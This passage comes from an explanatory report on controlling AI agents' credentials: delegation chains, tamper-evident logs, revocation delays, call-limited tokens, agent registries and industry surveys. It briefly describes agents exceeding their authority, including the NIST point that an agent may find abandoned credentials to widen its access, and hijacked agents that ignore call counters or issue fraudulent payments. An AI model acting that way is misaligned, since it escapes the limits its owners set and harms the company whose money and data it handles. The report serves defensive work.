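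The first version of the draft focuses on linear chains. Liu and colleagues leave other shapes, such as a diamond in which several paths of delegation meet at the same agent, to possible extensions. Suppose the retrieval agent gives the drafting agent permission to read the invoices, and the anomaly agent gives it permission to use the list of flagged payments. A list with one predecessor per handoff can't represent both sources. The company could issue two tokens with separate chains, but neither token would show that the batch depended on both.

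### An unaltered log with a payment missing

Signed handoffs don't stop someone from deleting or rewriting a log. A *tamper-evident* log makes such changes detectable. Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* (2026) describes one for agents, based on claims by Traefik Labs, which sells the gateway that produces it.

The gateway writes an entry for each call it allows or refuses. It then adds a cryptographic fingerprint of its logs to a *transparency log*, an append-only list of such fingerprints. Witnesses run by people outside the platform team check that later versions of the list extend the earlier ones. If the platform team changes or removes a payment entry the witnesses have already covered, the remaining records no longer match, even if the team controls the log and its signing key.

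The witnesses can't detect a payment that bypassed the gateway, because it left no entry there and every fingerprint still matches. They also can't detect a spliced chain, because the log preserves whatever the gateway recorded. The company still has to keep the original entries, because they can't be recovered from the fingerprints.

A company can test whether the gateway log is complete by comparing it with an independent source, such as the payments system. Every payment there should have a matching gateway entry, and a payment without one either bypassed the gateway or wasn't logged because of a fault. Help Net Security also notes that a full investigation needs application records, because the gateway doesn't record the business outcome. The log may show that the gateway allowed the call to issue batch 417, but not whether the bank then rejected half the payments.

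### Authorized is not the same as intended

Even a complete, unaltered log with a genuine delegation chain may contain a valid authorization for a payment that the employee had told the agents to hold.

Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) reports the same concern from Dominic Forrest, chief technology officer of iProov. He worries about agents that can show a valid login but whose specific intent nobody has verified. The gap is real, though iProov sells identity checks and so has a commercial interest in raising it.

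The best evidence of what the employee wanted is her original message, stored before any agent restates it, although a vague request will still leave her intent unclear. The summary in Liu and colleagues' record is weaker evidence because the delegating agent prepares the handoff proposal. If that agent has already dropped a limit she set, two valid signatures on its summary prove only that it passed on the wrong instruction.

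An approval tied to the exact batch comes closer, because she has seen the vendors and amounts. The draft by Liu and colleagues lets the authorization server ask the user to review a delegation first, for example when it involves a new agent or a high-risk operation. But people who get frequent requests learn to click without reading. Ryan Galluzzo of the US standards agency NIST warned of "consent exhaustion" at the conference that Biometric Update covered. A record that she approved 60 requests in ten minutes would be rather poor evidence that she read them.

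### The AUDIT session at IETF 127

These proposals would be more useful if different companies' systems produced records in a common format. Sweeney, who is proposing a standard of his own, claims in *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* that no existing standard defines a portable, immutable record of which agent used whose credential, for what operation and through which delegation chain.

In May 2026, Ericsson's Kühlewind asked the IETF for a session aimed at forming a working group on the problem. Henk Birkholz and Microsoft's Pam Dingle joined the request. They proposed an architecture, a common data model for audit records, and a way to carry audit information from one interaction to the next, possibly in a web request's headers or in OAuth tokens. Only the data model would be entirely new, since the rest would adapt existing protocols. Their accompanying draft, *Agent Auditing Architecture*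 (2026), aims to let someone reconstruct the whole chain from the user's intent to execution, even if the delegation changes along the way.

The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July, but the subject still got a "Birds of a Feather" session at IETF 127, held in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November. The IETF's *Birds of a Feather (BOF)* defines such a session as an initial discussion of a topic.

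The IETF agenda allotted 90 minutes and barred presentations of draft solutions. Kühlewind was to explain the architecture, including the difference between logging and auditing. Three speakers had five minutes each to present use cases: an ordinary end user, a company setting up cloud services, and the auditing of audio and text. The longest item was a half-hour open discussion of the scope and charter of a possible working group, which suggests that the organisers had not yet settled either. The agenda does not record the outcome. Even after a favourable outcome, someone would still have had to write the data model and the protocol extensions.

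### What the record reveals about the employee

The agenda also listed privacy. A shared task identifier, the name of every agent in the chain and a copy of the original request would all help an investigator, but they would also reveal more about the person behind the agent to every service that receives them. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, written after IETF 127, Flanagan (2026) asks why anyone wants to identify agents and what identifying them means for the people they act for.

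She considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason for identifying agents. If she asks an agent to book a trip and it exceeds her budget, someone has to decide who pays, and it would help to know which parties were involved, what authority they had and what they did. Services may also want to identify agents to block malicious requests, serve them more efficiently or protect advertising income. These purposes require different information, and some may not require the agent's identity.

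Checking an agent's authority doesn't always require knowing who gave it. An outside payments provider has to know that the company authorised the batch, but it may not need the names of the employee or her agents.

Flanagan is most worried about information that lets separate services connect one person's activities. Visits to several airline websites reveal that someone might travel, but an agent's instructions could also reveal that the traveler needs a flight suited to a medical condition, at a certain price, to attend a job interview without her employer finding out. No single service needs all of that information, but a common identifier could let someone combine it.

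This conflicts directly with accountability, because the identifier that lets an investigator join the logs also lets anyone else with access to them join them. The conflict is milder for the vendor payments, because the company already knows who works in finance and has a strong claim to know who moved its money. But even there, a stored copy of every prompt also records in detail how the employee works, and her manager could use that record for other purposes.

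Companies could keep the details in their own records and send outsiders only what they need. The consent reference in Liu and colleagues' draft would suit this, since it can be a number that means nothing outside the company. But the same draft puts the agents' identifiers, and optionally the policy and summary, in the access token, where a receiving service can normally read them. A company could instead use a different identifier with each outside service and keep the table that connects them. An investigator at the payments provider would then need the company's cooperation to reconstruct the chain, and would have to trust that nobody had altered the table. Witnesses like those in Traefik's design could help confirm that nobody had.

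The splicing report points out that in a nested `act` claim, a chain shortened for privacy looks the same as one spliced by an attacker. It proposes replacing each removed step with a signed statement that something was removed. The provider would then know that another agent had been involved, and an investigator with a good reason could ask the company which one.

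## Credentials and agents that outlive their task

The agent that issued batch 417 too early may still be able to issue payments after the batch is finished, because nobody has removed its permission. This is an example of *permission sprawl*, the build-up of identities, credentials and permissions that no current task needs.

### How permissions accumulate

A company's permissions are a stock, which grants increase and only three things reduce:

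permissions next week = permissions now + granted − expired − revoked − removed with their agent

Finishing a task doesn't remove the permissions an agent was given for it. A company that starts 50 agents a week and gives each one six permissions adds 300 permissions a week. If administrators remove 240 a week, or 80% of the number added, the total still grows by more than 3,000 a year.

If permissions expire automatically, the number active at any time levels off at the number granted per week times the number of weeks each one lasts. At 300 grants a week, that is 3,900 if each permission lasts 13 weeks and about two if each lasts an hour. Giving each sub-agent its own narrow credential therefore increases the number of grants but doesn't have to cause sprawl.

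A permission can also become excessive without any new grant. Tallam points out that teams change members and that developers update an agent's configuration without reviewing its access.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from six national cyber agencies led by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), describes a similar case. In its hypothetical scenario, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at deployment. An attacker later compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the power to change contracts and approve payments.

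Sprawl includes three problems that need different remedies.

| Problem | Example | What fixes it | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused permission | The drafting agent can still change vendors' bank details | Narrowing its role | Replacing its key |
| Orphaned agent | The nightly reconciliation still runs after its owner has left | A new owner, or removal | A report on unused permissions, since it may use all of them |
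| Leaked credential | A key to the payments system appears in a log file | Revoking and replacing the key | Narrowing the role, which limits the damage but leaves the thief with access |

### Short lifetimes and tokens tied to a key

A leaked token is useless once it expires, so the simplest protection is a short lifetime. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise companies to replace permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete. The US standards agency NIST gave similar advice in August 2026, according to *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* on the Japanese trade site @IT. NIST noted that long-lived keys can end up unencrypted in configuration files and logs, and that an agent may find abandoned credentials and use them to widen its own access. An old key can therefore give more access to an agent that had no part in the original task.

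Short token lifetimes help only if the authorization server checks at each renewal that the agent should still have access. They also make agents depend on that server, because an outage longer than the token's lifetime stops the work.

A thief can use a stolen bearer token until it expires. The company can prevent this by tying the token to a private key that the agent holds.

With *mutual TLS*, the agent and the service each present a certificate when they open an encrypted connection. The token contains a fingerprint of the agent's certificate, and the service rejects the token if the connection uses a different certificate. If a gateway ends the agent's connection and opens its own, the service doesn't receive the agent's certificate directly, so the gateway has to pass on the certificate's details and the service has to trust the gateway. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend mutual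 TLS for every call between agents and from agents to services.

*DPoP* (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), an OAuth extension, puts the proof in each web request instead. The agent signs a short statement of the address it is calling, the type of request and the time, and the token contains a fingerprint of the matching public key. A thief with a copied token can't sign a new statement. A copied statement might briefly work again at the same address, unless the service tracks those it has already accepted.

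Both methods require the agent to have a key, and a developer who pastes a permanent one into a configuration file recreates the original problem. *SPIFFE*, a standard for identifying running software, avoids this. A component on the machine checks facts about the program, such as which container it runs in, and gives it a short-lived credential under a name like `spiffe://company.example/finance/drafting-agent`. The company has to trust the machine and that component. As on Google Cloud, sub-agents in the same process may share one identity.

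None of these methods stops an attacker who controls the agent itself, because a hijacked drafting agent can sign requests with its own key. They also do nothing about unused permissions or orphaned agents.

### Calls after the employee withdraws access

If the employee withdraws the drafting agent's access while its token still has 600 seconds left, the payments system keeps accepting the token until it expires, because it checks the token's signature and expiry time without contacting the authorization server. At five calls a second, the agent can make 5 × 600 = 3,000 more calls. Eight sub-agents with similar tokens can make 24,000 in total.

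The payments system could check every call with the authorization server. This would stop almost everything immediately, but *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) notes that an online check slows each transaction by adding a network request.

It could instead fetch a list of revocations every few seconds. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) measured the resulting delay with a component that checks an agent's authority before carrying out its cloud operations. The broker checked for revocations every five seconds and began refusing requests an average of 2.6 seconds after a revocation, and at most 5.2 seconds after. When it lost contact with the revocation service, it refused all requests once its stored copy of the list had expired, in each of 1,000 test cases. This is safer, but an outage then stops legitimate payments too.

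A third option is to limit the number of calls that each token allows.

| Control | Longest delay | Calls by one agent | Calls by eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token expires | 600 seconds | 3,000 | 24,000 |
| Revocation list, at the broker's measured maximum | 5.2 seconds | 26 | 208 |
| Limit of 50 calls per token | 10 seconds at this speed | 50 | 400 |

The revocation list lets through fewer calls than the limit of 50 when an agent makes five calls a second, but at 100 calls a second it would let through 520, while the limit would still be 50.

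The broker's checks together added 28.2 milliseconds per operation on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and 136.9 on AWS. Issuing a fresh credential for each operation, a step unrelated to revocation, accounted for 43% of the added time on Kubernetes and 34% on AWS.

### Limiting calls instead of time

The call limit is the main proposal of *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026). Parakhin, an engineer at Okta, compares a token to a processor's local copy of data in memory. The copy was correct when the processor made it, but the original may have changed since.

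Each token allows n calls. The agent then has to ask the authority for a new token, which the authority refuses if it has revoked the agent's access. An agent that has made k calls with its current token when its access is revoked can make n − k more, so it can never make more than n, however fast it works. If tokens instead expire at a set time, the number of calls an agent can make after revocation depends on its speed. South's white paper had already suggested limiting credentials by number of uses, and Parakhin adds a simulation and the argument for the bound.

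The simulation compares four strategies in three scenarios. Time passes in abstract units called ticks. Each figure is the average number of unauthorized operations over ten runs.

| Strategy | One fast agent updating sales records | Ten agents in a payment chain | Five agents, revoked after suspicious behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a revocation notice to every agent | 500 | 14.9 | 108.0 |
| Wait for the token to expire | 6,000 | 29.9 | 2,950.8 |
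| Check for revocation at intervals | 2,400 | 35.3 | 10.8 |
| Limit the number of calls | 50 | 32.3 | 16.0 |

Parakhin emphasises the first scenario, where the call limit reduces unauthorized operations by a factor of 120 compared with waiting for expiry. This factor follows directly from the settings, because an agent making 100 calls per tick on a token valid for 60 ticks makes 6,000 calls, and the limit was 50. The factor of 184 in the third scenario also depends on the settings. The tokens were valid for 3,000 ticks but the simulation ran for only 300, so none could expire.

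In the payment chain, the scenario closest to the vendor payments, the limit of 60 calls did slightly worse than waiting for expiry. Slow agents take a long time to use up a call limit. An agent that makes one call an hour would take more than two days to use up a 50-call token with no expiry time. Companies should therefore set both a call limit and an expiry time, and end the token at whichever comes first.

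For an agent with a steady, known speed, a time limit and a call limit are interchangeable. At five calls a second, a ten-second token allows 50 calls. The call limit helps when the speed is unknown or an attacker can increase it. If a hijacked agent made 100 calls a second, the same token would allow 1,000. Tallam overstates this work by citing it as showing that revocation based on time is "architecturally wrong for autonomous agents".

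Smaller budgets mean more frequent renewals. Parakhin puts the overhead at 2% of operations with a limit of 50 and 10% with a limit of 10. These are shares of calls, not of time. If a renewal took a tenth of a second, the drafting agent's work would take about 1% longer with a limit of 50 and 5% longer with a limit of 10. For very fast agents, the delay would be proportionally much longer. The simulated sales agent used up 50 calls in half a tick, and Parakhin assumes that a renewal takes one tick. If the agent had to wait for each renewal, it would spend two-thirds of its time waiting.

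The bound also depends on which system counts the calls. In the published simulation, the agent stores its remaining budget in its own state, but a hijacked agent could ignore that counter. The payments system could count instead, which works well for one service. If several services accept the same token, they need a shared count, which again requires a network request for every call.

The bound applies to each agent's permission separately, so the total can keep growing with the number of sub-agents unless each sub-agent's budget comes out of its parent's. The same is true of the payment limits in Asor's draft.

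A limit of 50 calls could still allow 50 fraudulent payments. Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker might choose the most damaging calls, and leaves this problem open. A company could set a higher limit for reading records and require a new approval for every payment. Revoking access can't erase what an agent has already read. The simulations involved at most ten agents and three levels of delegation, and nobody has reported a test on a working authorization server.

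### Revoking a whole chain

If the employee withdraws the orchestrator's access, the drafting agent and its assembling agent should also lose theirs. Because token exchange doesn't link the new token to the old one, the authorization server may be unable to identify which tokens to revoke. Tokens that agents narrow offline are even harder to revoke, because the server may never receive a record of them.

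*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* suggests two ways to deal with this. The first is to make every token short-lived, for example five minutes, and refuse to renew it after a revocation. The delay can add up along a chain if each renewal checks only the token directly above:

1. The employee withdraws access just after the orchestrator renews its token, which stays valid for five minutes.
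2. Just before it expires, the drafting agent renews its own token and gets another five minutes.
3. Just before that one expires, the assembling agent does the same.

The assembling agent can then work for almost 15 minutes, or about 4,500 calls at five per second. A rule that no token may outlast its parent, as in Asor's draft, would limit the whole chain to five minutes.

The second way, as in AgentCap, is for each token to contain a reference to its parent, so that the service can check every token in the chain for revocation. Nobody has to find the descendants, because each one identifies its ancestors when it makes a call. This assumes that the service has an up-to-date revocation record for every token in the chain, including those from other companies.

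Revoking every token doesn't stop work that agents have already handed to an outside system. Suppose the drafting agent has sent batch 417 to an outside payments provider for release at noon, and the employee withdraws its access at 11:40. The orchestrator confirms the cancellation, the agents' processes end, and the authorization server revokes their tokens. The provider still releases the batch at noon, because it has already accepted the instruction and doesn't check the token again. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, analyse cases of this kind and show that none of the three confirmations (of cancellation, process termination and token revocation) proves that the work has stopped.

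Shutting down every agent below the orchestrator can also interrupt legitimate work. The anomaly agent might also be working for the company treasurer, with his separate permission. Deleting it would interrupt his work, but leaving it running might let it continue the employee's work under the treasurer's permission.

Zhu and Wang's protocol deals with both problems:

1. A central ledger ends the employee's grant, so nobody can issue new authority under it.
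2. Each provider installs a *fence*, after which it refuses any action that depends on the old grant.
3. Each provider and agent platform accounts for what is still open, including tasks, queued messages, scheduled jobs and other credentials. Work can continue only if it switches to a different grant that is sufficient by itself.
4. A coordinator matches the messages that each system sent with those that others received, so that nothing is missed in transit.
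5. A verifier reports that the old authority is finished, that it is still live, or that the evidence is insufficient. A timeout never counts as success.

This standard is demanding because every system that can act on the employee's authority has to take part. If a provider offers no suitable evidence, the result is undetermined. The protocol also doesn't reverse payments the provider made before its fence.

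The protocol produced the expected result in all 17 of the researchers' test cases, none of which involved a real provider. An action scheduled earlier still went through in the runs with only a cancellation or only the first step, but not in the runs with a fence. These tests show that the software follows the design, and that ending a grant in a central ledger isn't enough to stop an action already scheduled. A company that can't adopt the whole protocol could still ask its payments provider to check the employee's permission when releasing a batch as well as when accepting it.

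### Registering, reviewing and removing agents

Revocation only helps if somebody knows an agent exists and decides it should stop. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend a trusted registry that ties each agent's identity to an approved role. Companies should periodically compare the registry with the agents that are running, and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't in it. An unregistered agent then fails visibly instead of running unnoticed. But an agent with a fixed key for an outside service can still reach that service, which doesn't check the company's registry.

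For each agent, the registry should include at least its purpose, its permissions, an expiry date and an owner with the authority to shut it down. When an owner leaves, the process that closes her account should also list her agents so that someone can take them over or remove them.

Many companies review their employees' access, perhaps every quarter. A manager receives a list of people and permissions and confirms which ones they still need. This works reasonably well because employees stay for months or years and HR knows when they leave, but it works badly for agents that exist for minutes. If a company starts 1,000 anomaly agents a day and each runs for two minutes, about 1.4 of them are running at any moment. A quarterly review of live agents would find one or two of the roughly 90,000 that ran during the quarter.

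Reviewers would do better to examine the template that creates these agents, such as Microsoft's blueprint. They can check its permissions, its owner, who may start agents from it and how long each agent may last. The individual agents then expire without needing their own reviews. A permanent agent, such as the nightly reconciliation agent, can be reviewed separately, ideally with a record of the permissions it has used.

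To remove an agent, the company has to cancel its schedules and queued work, stop its sub-agents, and revoke any keys it holds for outside services, as well as delete its directory entry. It should keep the agent's logs and public keys for investigators.

Under the guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners, agents also shouldn't start unapproved delegations without expiry timers and recorded grant chains, and a central policy decision point should check every request. The guidance sets no lifetimes and doesn't specify how often to compare the registry with the running agents. It recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would probably exclude preparing vendor payments.

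NIST's guidance is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project to work out how existing standards apply to agents. The draft asked how companies should issue, update and revoke agents' credentials, and whether an agent's identity should persist or last for one task, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

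It drew more than 600 responses. On 27 October, NIST published ten principles, including that an agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST acknowledges current standards and technology don't yet fully meet all ten. Detailed instructions are due later in the project.

### What the surveys asked

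The Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit that publishes security research, has run several surveys on how companies manage agents. For each of the two surveys below, the sponsor paid for the work and helped write the questionnaire.

| | Strata survey | Token Security survey |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's business | Identity management software | Software that finds and controls agents |
| Date | September and October 2025 | January 2026 |
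| Responses from IT and security professionals | 285 | 418 |
| Main subject | Readiness to manage agents' identities | Unknown agents, incidents and removal |

In the first survey, 18% of respondents were highly confident that their identity systems could manage agents, 35% were moderately confident and 29% were slightly confident, according to Strata Identity. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that 21% had an agent registry that updates in real time, 32% had one that doesn't, 32% planned to build one within a year, 8% had none and 9% were unsure.

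The second survey, Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), covers sprawl more directly. In it, 68% of respondents said they review agents' permissions, but only 21% had a formal process for removing agents, and 19% were highly confident that they fully retire them. If these answers are accurate, companies pay more attention to what agents may do than to whether they should still exist.

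Some of the headline results are weaker than they look. In the survey behind a Cloud Security Alliance (2026) press release, 82% of enterprises reported finding previously unknown agents in the past year. The headline claim is that 82% have unknown agents, but that figure would include a company that found one and registered it, perhaps because its monitoring works. The Alliance also reports that 65% had an incident involving an agent and 61% reported data exposure as a result. If the 61% refers only to companies with an incident, as the wording suggests, it is about 40% of all respondents.

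Two other Alliance surveys have the same limits. In the *Agent identity report* from Aembit, which sells access management for software, 74% of respondents said agents often receive more access than they need, and a third were unsure how often their agents' credentials change. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks via NHI*, 51% reported no clear ownership of AI identities.

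Companies that sell a remedy paid for these surveys, which collect opinions and self-reports from people who chose to answer. The results are fair evidence that security staff are worried and that many companies lack basic procedures, but they don't measure excess access. Respondents can say that agents have too many permissions, or that they feel confident, without having checked what access the agents have.

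To measure it, a company could compare what it has granted with what its logs show agents using:

unused share = permissions granted but not used in the period ÷ permissions granted

If the drafting agent has 12 permissions and used three in the past 90 days, its unused share is 75%. Some of the other nine may still be necessary, such as one for the year-end accounts. The measure also misses an orphaned agent that uses all its permissions every night. So the company would also need to count the running agents that have no current owner and the credentials that still work after their task has ended.
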